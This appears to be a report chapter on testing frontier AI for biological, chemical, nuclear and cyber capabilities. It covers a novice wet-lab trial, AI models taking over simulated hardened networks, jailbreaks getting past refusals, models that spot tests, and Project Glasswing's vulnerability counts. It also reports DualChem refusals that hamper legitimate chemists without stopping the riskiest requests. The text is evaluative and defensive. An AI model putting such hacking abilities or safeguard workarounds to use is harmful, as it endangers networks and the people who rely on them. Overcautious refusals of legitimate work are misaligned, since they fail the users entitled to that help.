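Hong and colleagues tested whether models' knowledge helps beginners do physical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and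 measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that combining them would not produce anything dangerous.

The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before assessment, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

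The main measure was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time.

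The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

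These findings deserve less weight than the main one. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and they didn't correct for testing several tasks at once, which raises the chance that a result looks significant by luck. Still, the results were consistent across steps, so a small real benefit seems more likely than none.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial, and staff at several AI companies helped with its design and operations. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design, which limits how much any commercial interest could have shaped the result.

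### How a high written score and a null trial can both be right

The expert who writes a test question helps the model by noticing that something is wrong, deciding which details matter and describing them in technical language. A novice whose cultured cells are dying may not notice, may describe the wrong symptom, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues point out that people often use tests such as the VCT to predict how useful a model will be to novices, although experts wrote the questions.

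Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Many in the AI group did not use everything the models offered, and 40% never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so persuading people to use AI more might not have changed the result.

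The models also gave poor help with assembling DNA, a task that few people completed and one where novices most needed help. They often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. They did give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at that without AI. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

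When AI helps with only one task, the effect on how many people complete the whole sequence can be hard to detect. About 55.3% of the internet group grew cells successfully and 6.6% completed the whole sequence, so roughly 12% of those who passed the first task also passed the other two. If AI raised success at growing cells to 68.8% and changed nothing else, the completion rate would rise to about 8.2% (0.688 × 0.119). A trial would need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

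### What the trial leaves open about newer models

Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week, so the results mostly describe models from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues say that their estimate may not be a suitable measure of the worst case. They mention newer systems, specialised in biology, that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. Since those errors held people back at a task that few completed, fixing them could raise the overall completion rate more than better advice on growing cells would, though the trial can't show by how much.

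Users' skills and tools also change. How someone performs after four hours of training in 2025 is a poor guide to what they could do after a year of daily practice, or with software that runs laboratory equipment automatically.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one process. A novice working alone would have to get the equipment and materials and complete the whole process without attracting attention. The trial therefore can't show how likely a novice with AI would be to succeed in making a dangerous virus, even with the models it tested. It is better evidence of how much difference AI made to particular skills.

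Like the trial's designers, biology experts and skilled forecasters expected too much. Before the trial, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Both figures, and the gap between them, were far too large.

### Chemistry questions with two possible uses

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, tests knowledge and caution together. Scale AI released it in October 2026 with the US government's testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts compiled questions on areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private to prevent contamination.

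Earlier chemistry tests focused on openly harmful requests, but DualChem asks ambiguous questions, where the same procedure could produce a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models on these questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67%.

Scale also compared the models' assessments of each question's risk with the experts' and found large differences. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most people who ask such questions are presumably students and working chemists. The researchers also expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This is more worrying, because such a model inconveniences legitimate users without protecting against the most dangerous requests.

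Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The biology results show that written questions alone can't measure this. Accuracy of 67% is also less useful to a beginner than it sounds. If a project depends on five answers, and the model has an independent 67% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right only about 14% of the time. A trained chemist might catch mistakes that a novice probably won't, so the danger implied by the same score depends on who is asking.

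DualChem divides the work differently from the VCT. Scale contributed its experience in building tests, and the government contributed its knowledge of the risks. Scale says the policy decisions belong to the government. But Scale hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in governments finding this one useful.

### Nuclear tests that depend on secrets

The leading experts on nuclear weapons can't freely share what they know with an AI company. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Working in a top-secret environment, NNSA experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic believed this was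 the first time a leading AI model had been used in such an environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

Testing a model in a classified setting lets government experts ask questions that the developer's staff may not be cleared to read. But secrecy limits what the developer can learn. Testers may be unable to say which part of an answer is dangerous, because doing so would confirm a secret. A developer that can't see the questions also can't check whether its model did poorly because of a bad set-up or a refusal rather than a lack of knowledge. The public sees even less and must largely trust the government and the developer, even though the developer sells the model.

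The next stage of the collaboration avoided part of this problem by letting government experts judge prompts without revealing the physics behind their judgements. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an AI classifier, developed with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. It has to distinguish someone asking about reactors for a physics course from someone seeking help with a weapon. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA drew up a list of signs of nuclear risk. The partners tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, so they didn't have to use real users' conversations, and the NNSA checked whether its classifications were correct.

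In preliminary tests on 300 prompts, the classifier was right 96% of the time, which means it made about 12 mistakes. The overall figure doesn't distinguish missed threats from false alarms, and 300 prompts are too few to estimate how often rare errors occur. If half the prompts were harmless and the classifier cleared all of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2% (at 95% confidence), or 20,000 in a million harmless conversations.

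Anthropic has deployed the classifier on real Claude conversations and says early data suggest it performs well. It also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. But the classifier is a safeguard, and its accuracy does not show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, which was the question the NNSA began with in 2024.

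### Hacking tests on simulated networks

AISI's simulated networks come much closer to real hacking. Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, the weakly defended network, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos result on The Last Ones.

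These numbers are small. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because no earlier model had completed that simulation.

Zero Energy, the hardened network that AISI reported on in December, was a much larger step. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for corporate work, management and research. The protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The model started with a network connection but no login details, and was told only that it had to take administrative control of the research section.

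Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, and that its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models' methods may matter more than their speed, because fixing known vulnerabilities gives a defender little protection against an attacker who can find new ones. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen none of this on its earlier networks.

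AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The biology forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to help novices far more than it did. In both fields, then, expert judgement about what a model can do is a weak substitute for testing it.

### From Zero Energy to a real company

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for an attacker who bypasses or removes them, such as someone who steals the model or finds a reliable jailbreak. Many more people may soon be able to do this, because some developers release models that anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026, AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers will be able to download a model as capable at hacking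 as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

The software on Zero Energy's machines reacted automatically, but no defender, human or AI, was investigating alerts and responding to them. This condition probably inflates the result the most. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) then succeeds with probability 0.95^15.4, or about 45%, while one that takes 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) succeeds about 11% of the time. With a 20% chance of detection per hour, the faster model's success rate falls to about 3%. Speed made little difference on Zero Energy, where both models always eventually succeeded, but it could matter a great deal on a network that someone is watching.

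Even a 3% success rate would not make a company safe from an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach. Such an attacker would need about 31 attempts on average to succeed, costing roughly $5,000 in total model usage.

Irregular's tests provide some evidence on how well the models avoid detection. On short evasion exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 85%. The newer model was better at breaking in but not noticeably better at staying hidden, which is a good reason to repeat the Zero Energy test with defenders present.

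A misconfigured router let the model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models can get through a hardened outer boundary, but better evidence of what they can do once inside. An attack that starts inside the network is still a realistic danger, because attackers often first get in with a stolen password or a deceptive email.

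The error also shows a drawback of having no planted route. Any way in counts as a success, so the designers can't easily tell whether an attack was ingenious or exploited a mistake they made in building the network. Repeating all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs on a corrected network would largely settle the question and would cost only about $2,000 in model usage.

Several other conditions could make a real attack either harder or easier:

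| Condition in the test | Why a real attack could be harder | Why a real attack could be easier |
|---|---|---|
| One Windows protection for login secrets was off, because it worked poorly in the simulation | A well-run network may have it on | Some networks leave it off |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Newer updates may have closed the holes | Many organisations install updates late |
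| No cloud services | The attacker faces cloud-based security tools | Cloud accounts offer more ways in |
| No real users | An employee may notice something odd | Employees can be tricked, and reuse passwords |
| No old or forgotten systems | A messy network takes longer to map | Old systems often have known flaws |
| A single, narrow goal | A thief must also find the data and get it out | An attacker can settle for an easier target |

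Zorz adds that AISI expects a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model to improve the results. Constantin (2026) reports a similar case in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, where only Claude Mythos finished an attack on a live network until a cheap harness helped other models match it. AISI's test is a poor guide to uplift because it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also covers only OpenAI's models so far, although AISI expects to test those of other developers.

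Reports of real attacks look quite different from Zero Energy. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that even the models that reached real systems by accident during security evaluations that summer mostly got in by basic means, such as exposed login details.

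The Last Ones, with its weak defences, may therefore resemble the victims of current attacks more closely than Zero Energy does. A closed model first completed The Last Ones in April, and open models were four to seven months behind, so the autumn rise came roughly when attackers would have been gaining comparable ability. The timing could be a coincidence, because the NCSC also says that the attackers' tools don't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't otherwise do. It says AI has so far added speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost.

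## How can abilities that help defenders be tested?

Attack scores are weak evidence of defensive ability, partly because attackers and defenders can tolerate different mistakes. An attacker who gets into one of 20 targets has succeeded, but a defender has caused an incident if one of 20 repairs takes down the company's payment system. Defenders also have to investigate every false alarm and fix each flaw before an attacker finds it. Evaluators therefore need to build a defensive test around the defender's own errors, workload and time limits.

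### What to measure

**Precision** is the share of a tool's reports that describe real flaws. Suppose a model scans 10,000 small units of code, 100 of which contain a flaw. It catches 90 of them but flags 2% of the sound units, which adds 198 false alarms. Its precision is 90 ÷ 288, or about 31%. If it flagged only 0.1% of the sound units, it would raise about 10 false alarms and its precision would be 90%. An attacker would care much less about this improvement, because they need only one of the 90 real flaws. Precision can't be the only measure, because a tool that reports a single obvious flaw and misses the other 99 has perfect precision.

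**The share of flaws correctly repaired** is harder to score. A correct repair stops the original attack and close variants of it, and leaves the product working as before. A model can block almost any attack by deleting the feature that contains the flaw, so bad repairs can pass a test that only reruns the attack.

**Time to repair** matters because attackers may find the same flaw before it is fixed. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each day, they will find it before a two-week repair is ready about 13% of the time, and before a 90-day repair is ready about 60% of the time. Ideally, testers measure the time until users install the repair, which can be long after its release.

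**Cost per accepted fix** combines the other measures:

cost per accepted fix = (computing cost + number of reports × cost of reviewing one) ÷ number of fixes accepted

In the example above, suppose the scan costs $5,000, each review costs $100, and the software's maintainers (the people who look after its code) accept 60 fixes. Each accepted fix then costs about $563 if there are 288 reports, or $250 if there are about 100. Most of the money goes on reviewing, so halving the price of the model would save less than halving the number of false alarms.

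### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

*BountyBench* (2025) scores these three abilities separately, using 40 cases from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report or fix flaws. It values each success at the bounty for that case, then compares the total with the cost of running the agent on all 40 cases, including those it failed. Together, the agents completed repairs worth $14,793.50 and discoveries worth $5,825.

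Defence was ahead by a factor of about 2.5 on this test, but an agent repairing a flaw was given a report describing it, while an agent looking for flaws had to find them itself. Bounties for reporting flaws may also be set on a different scale from bounties for fixing them. The researchers recorded the cost of exploiting the flaws but assigned no dollar value to the exploits, so the dollar figures are not a direct comparison of defenders with attackers.

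From 2023 to 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which required systems to do the defensive work from start to finish. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had used simplified programs on an artificial computer design. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper from a competing team, the newer contest used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Finalists also had to publish their systems, which made the tools available to defenders. Evaluators of dangerous abilities would rarely want to publish the systems they test.

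*PatchIsland* (2026) describes a competition in which teams uploaded their systems to the organisers' cloud service and could not intervene afterwards. The systems had to find flaws and write repairs without human help, and they earned separate points for each task. Sometimes they examined a whole program, and sometimes only a recent change to it, which is closer to what a software company needs every day. Domain experts had planted flaws modelled on real ones, but systems could also score by finding and repairing previously unknown flaws.

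Test organisers can plant flaws in software and count how many an AI system misses. They can't do this with ordinary software, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in it. But experts can only plant the kinds of flaws they think of, so a system could do well on the test and still miss unfamiliar kinds.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) examines only repair, using the competition's Java tasks. The flaws often span several files and depend on project-specific concepts. A repair system can run a script to check its work, but the script gives no other guidance on what the code should do. This resembles real maintenance, where passing the existing tests is necessary but doesn't prove that a repair is right. A system that can retry many times might therefore pass the check by chance with a wrong repair.

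For this reason, people still have to read the repairs. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition based on its full data, checked AI-written repairs by hand and analysed the inaccurate ones teams had submitted. It concludes that such systems can find and repair flaws in real software at scale, but that their reliability lags well behind what the techniques can do. A company can use an unreliable repair tool if an engineer checks each change. If the company installs repairs automatically, and each has an independent 95% chance of being sound, a batch of 100 has less than a 1% chance of containing no bad repairs.

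Language models have quickly become better at finding flaws since *BountyBench*. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), they found under 20% of the flaws on the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Repair's 2025 advantage may therefore have shrunk or disappeared, at least on benchmarks.

### Working out what an intruder did

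Defenders also have to analyse incidents to find out how an intruder got in, which machines they reached and whether they are still there. A fair test needs records of an attack whose course the evaluators already know, mixed with plenty of innocent activity. The British cyber ranges could supply such records, because the testers can log every step an AI attacker takes. Evaluators could then measure how many compromised machines a model identifies, how many clean ones it wrongly flags and how long it takes.

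A test of whether a model can detect attacks needs a realistic proportion of innocent activity. Suppose a company logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to an attack, and a model flags 95% of the attack events and 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and 19 correct ones. On a test with equal numbers of malicious and innocent events, 99.9% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

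Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This shows that the model can be useful in such work, but one success doesn't show how often it works. Nobody outside the bank can tell how many frauds the model missed or how many honest transfers it questioned.

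### Project Glasswing as a field test

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any public release. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners mostly searched their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic used the model to search open-source projects.

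By late May the partners had reported finding more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-alarm rate lower than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

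Mozilla's result is the most useful because it counts repairs as well as discoveries. But the comparison involves two versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Running both models on the same code with the same budget would show how much of the difference came from the model.

According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic raised the partners' total in October to at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, and counted another 5,500 from open-source scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. It gave no matching total for repairs, so it is hard to tell how much safer the software became.

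Outsiders can follow the open-source work much better, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

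Anthropic keeps a public ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

### The critics' reading

Those ledger figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Garrity argues that the project produces far more work than security. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that findings lose value while they wait, because somebody else finds and fixes the same flaw.

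He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid. Results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, support his doubt. Of 34 reports that the curl project had published, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Even if all nine prove real, only 44% of the reports will have been valid.

The two percentages measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix as true positives. The 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic gives priority to the more serious candidates, so the rate may not hold for the rest. VulnCheck links the curl reports to a newer service, OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review. Many people have also already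 searched curl's code, and when real flaws are rare, the same false-alarm rate produces much lower precision.

Garrity has weaker evidence about how dangerous the flaws are. He traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That could mean most of the flaws were unimportant, but it could also be because defenders found them first.

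The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. The ledger partly addresses this. Each entry includes a hash, a digital fingerprint that Anthropic computes from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash, so it can't alter a finding unnoticed. But a hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious, and the ledger doesn't cover what partners found in their own products.

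### Anthropic's reading

Anthropic says that finding flaws has become easy and that people can't keep up with the rest of the work. In May it gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day period before disclosure, some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them, and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

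Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares the two accounts and finds that VulnCheck's numbers are right but that it chose the less favourable count. The ledger marked 217 findings as "fixed", whereas maintainers had released patches for 629. About 4% of reported flaws had a fix on the ledger count, and about 12% on the broader count. Both figures are low partly because many of the reports were recent. The ledger held at most 2,489 live entries in early September, after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals, and 5,276 in early November, so more than half were new. This can't explain why so few of the older entries were newly marked "fixed" in those eight weeks.

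Maintainers aren't responsible for all the delay. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through that review. Some confirmed findings were duplicates, and Anthropic says it hadn't yet reported others because it lacked the capacity. Repairs seem to go faster when firms work on their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

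Anthropic also reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, and 86% of the reported serious flaws were still open at the time. If the easy repairs came first, two weeks is far too low an estimate for the rest. The share of flaws repaired within 30 or 90 days of a report would be a better measure, because unrepaired flaws would lower it. Even two weeks is slow compared with the Astra models, which found new flaws and took over a hardened network within hours.

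Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanner, which checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed about 96 (80%) of them. That is 1.25 reports per repair, compared with about eight for Anthropic's open-source work so far. Anthropic's approach has still produced more than six times as many repairs. Whether it was worth the extra burden on maintainers depends on how valuable their time is and what else they would have done with it, which neither Cornelißen nor Anthropic has measured.

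The findings on repair from *BountyBench* and Glasswing can therefore both be correct. An AI agent can be good at writing a patch for a flaw that someone has already described, while the whole process of confirming and reporting the flaw, then reviewing and releasing the patch, stays slow. A benchmark that ends once the patch is written will not measure most of the delay. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

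### Trusted access and the safeguards it removes

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, which also hampers legitimate defenders. Anthropic now offers vetted users three levels of access. Defense Access allows tasks such as responding to incidents and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a few organisations authorised to test safety systems.

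Anthropic tested the access levels with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

These results suggest that the tiers control offensive work roughly as intended, but they don't show that Defense Access works well for defence. To show that, Anthropic would need to run a set of purely defensive tasks and count how many the safeguards wrongly block. Defensive tasks are hard to separate from offensive ones, since a defender often has to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real or that a patch has closed it.

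### The dispute over a head start

Anthropic argues that defenders of important software should get early access to Mythos Preview because other companies will soon build models as capable, perhaps without strong safeguards, and defenders should use the time before then. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic warned in an internal draft, leaked before the launch, of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

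A head start helps defenders only as far as they can fix flaws before it ends. If open models trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured, attackers could have downloaded a model comparable to the April one between August and November. By early November, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The big partners probably did better with their own products. Volunteer projects, though, seem to have been shorter of people with time to act on a model's findings than of early access to the model.

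Wider access also increases the risk of a leak, and unauthorised users did get access to Mythos Preview. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Glasswing grew by about that much when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 new members in June. The findings are also sensitive, because a list of thousands of reported but unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. That list grows whenever flaws are found faster than they are repaired.

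Others object that the developers are favouring some companies over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Many of Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's largest companies, and some sell security products. A small company that competes with them but doesn't have the model might lose customers for reasons unrelated to its skill.

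Starting with large firms is defensible, because fixing a widely used operating system or browser also protects people outside the programme. Anthropic has since widened access, and independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access. Only organisations can apply for the two higher levels, however, which puts freelance penetration testers at a disadvantage.

OSS Scanner has a similar limitation. It is free, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for established projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. The projects with the fewest maintainers, which arguably need the most help, may not qualify.

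In August, Anthropic tried a compromise in which customers could have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results without using the model directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports. This lets more defenders benefit while fewer people can misuse the model. But a customer who gets only a list of findings can't ask the model to pursue a hunch or investigate an intrusion in progress.

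### Biological defence

The biology tests described earlier offer almost no direct evidence on defence. The Virology Capabilities Test doesn't measure whether a laboratory that uses the model would get a vaccine sooner. Hong and colleagues studied novices, but most vaccine developers are trained scientists.

Sequence screening is probably the easiest defensive task to test. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. An evaluator can give an AI screener a mixture of harmless, dangerous and disguised sequences without anyone making the DNA. False alarms will outnumber real ones if dangerous orders are rare. For example, if one order in 100,000 is dangerous, a screener that catches 99% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others will stop about 1,000 legitimate orders for each dangerous one. The evaluator has to keep the test set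 secret, because the disguised sequences that get through would show people how to evade the screen.

The natural measure of **outbreak detection** is how many days of warning a model gives at a fixed number of false alarms per year. Evaluators can give the model old health records one day at a time, but a language model may already have read about the outbreak in training. A fair test needs outbreaks from after the model's training, which are few, or simulated outbreaks, which may be tidier than real ones.

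**Countermeasure design** takes longest to test. A laboratory can check within weeks or months whether an antibody that a model designed sticks to its target. Finding out whether the antibody is safe and works in people takes years of trials, by which time the model is obsolete. An early laboratory score is therefore only a partial measure of the model's ability, and evaluators should compare it with what experienced designers achieve with the same time and money.

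Trusted access is also harder to arrange for life scientists than for security professionals. A penetration tester can show written permission from a network's owner, but a virologist's university post and safety committee approval don't prove what the virologist will do with an answer. Mistakes also have longer-lasting consequences, because a patch makes knowledge of a software flaw less useful to attackers, while knowledge of how to grow a pathogen stays useful until there is a vaccine or treatment, and often afterwards. These differences favour giving life scientists narrow tools or selected outputs before unrestricted models, and testing how much legitimate research the remaining safeguards block.

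## What can evaluators learn from each depth of access to a model?

Several of the results above depended on what the developer let the testers do. AISI could measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra hacks because it had a version with the cyber safeguards off. Apollo Research could read GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it could see that the model had identified a possible test. With only ordinary customer accounts, both would probably have reported more reassuring results.

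Evaluators usually speak of three depths of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. Much of the argument for deeper access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). Queries alone can't rule out a failure, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Casper and colleagues argued that access to the internals gives a different kind of evidence about failures that nobody has yet triggered. When they wrote, as far as the public knew, outside tests of the leading closed models had relied almost entirely on black-box access.

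The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box are too coarse to describe a real test. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count a model without refusal training as black-box access because the tester still sees only its outputs, though it may answer questions that the public version would refuse. They class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues also define three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access with information about the model, but readers need to know exactly what the tester could do in order to interpret a result.

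### What a customer can see

Anyone with an account can test a released product. These tests reflect real use because the tester has the same model, filters and tools as every other user. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this as an advantage of black-box tests and argues that auditors should always have at least this much access. If a tester gets working help with an attack from the product, that is enough to show that a customer can get it too, without deeper access.

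When a model fails a test run through the public product, the result shows much less about its abilities than a success would. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that limits on how fast a customer may send requests can leave the tester with too few results for a reliable estimate. The test also comes late, since the public can already use the model.

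With pre-release access, an evaluator can test a model while the developer can still delay the launch or add protections. The evaluator queries a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. Training may continue after that, so the findings strictly apply only to that copy. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI what it describes as a representative launch checkpoint. An outsider can check such a description fairly easily by repeating a few of the tests on the product after launch. Evaluators could learn more by testing copies from several points in training. If an early copy can do something dangerous and the final one can't, later training has probably suppressed the ability, and somebody may be able to bring it back.

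### Removing the safeguards one layer at a time

When an AI product doesn't answer a request, an outsider who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse, persistent experts got past the model's own refusals. A classifier outside the model caught the important jailbreaks, and in the launch configuration the combined safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that the testers had found and verified. A customer who saw only a blocked request might have credited the model for protection that came from the safeguards around it.

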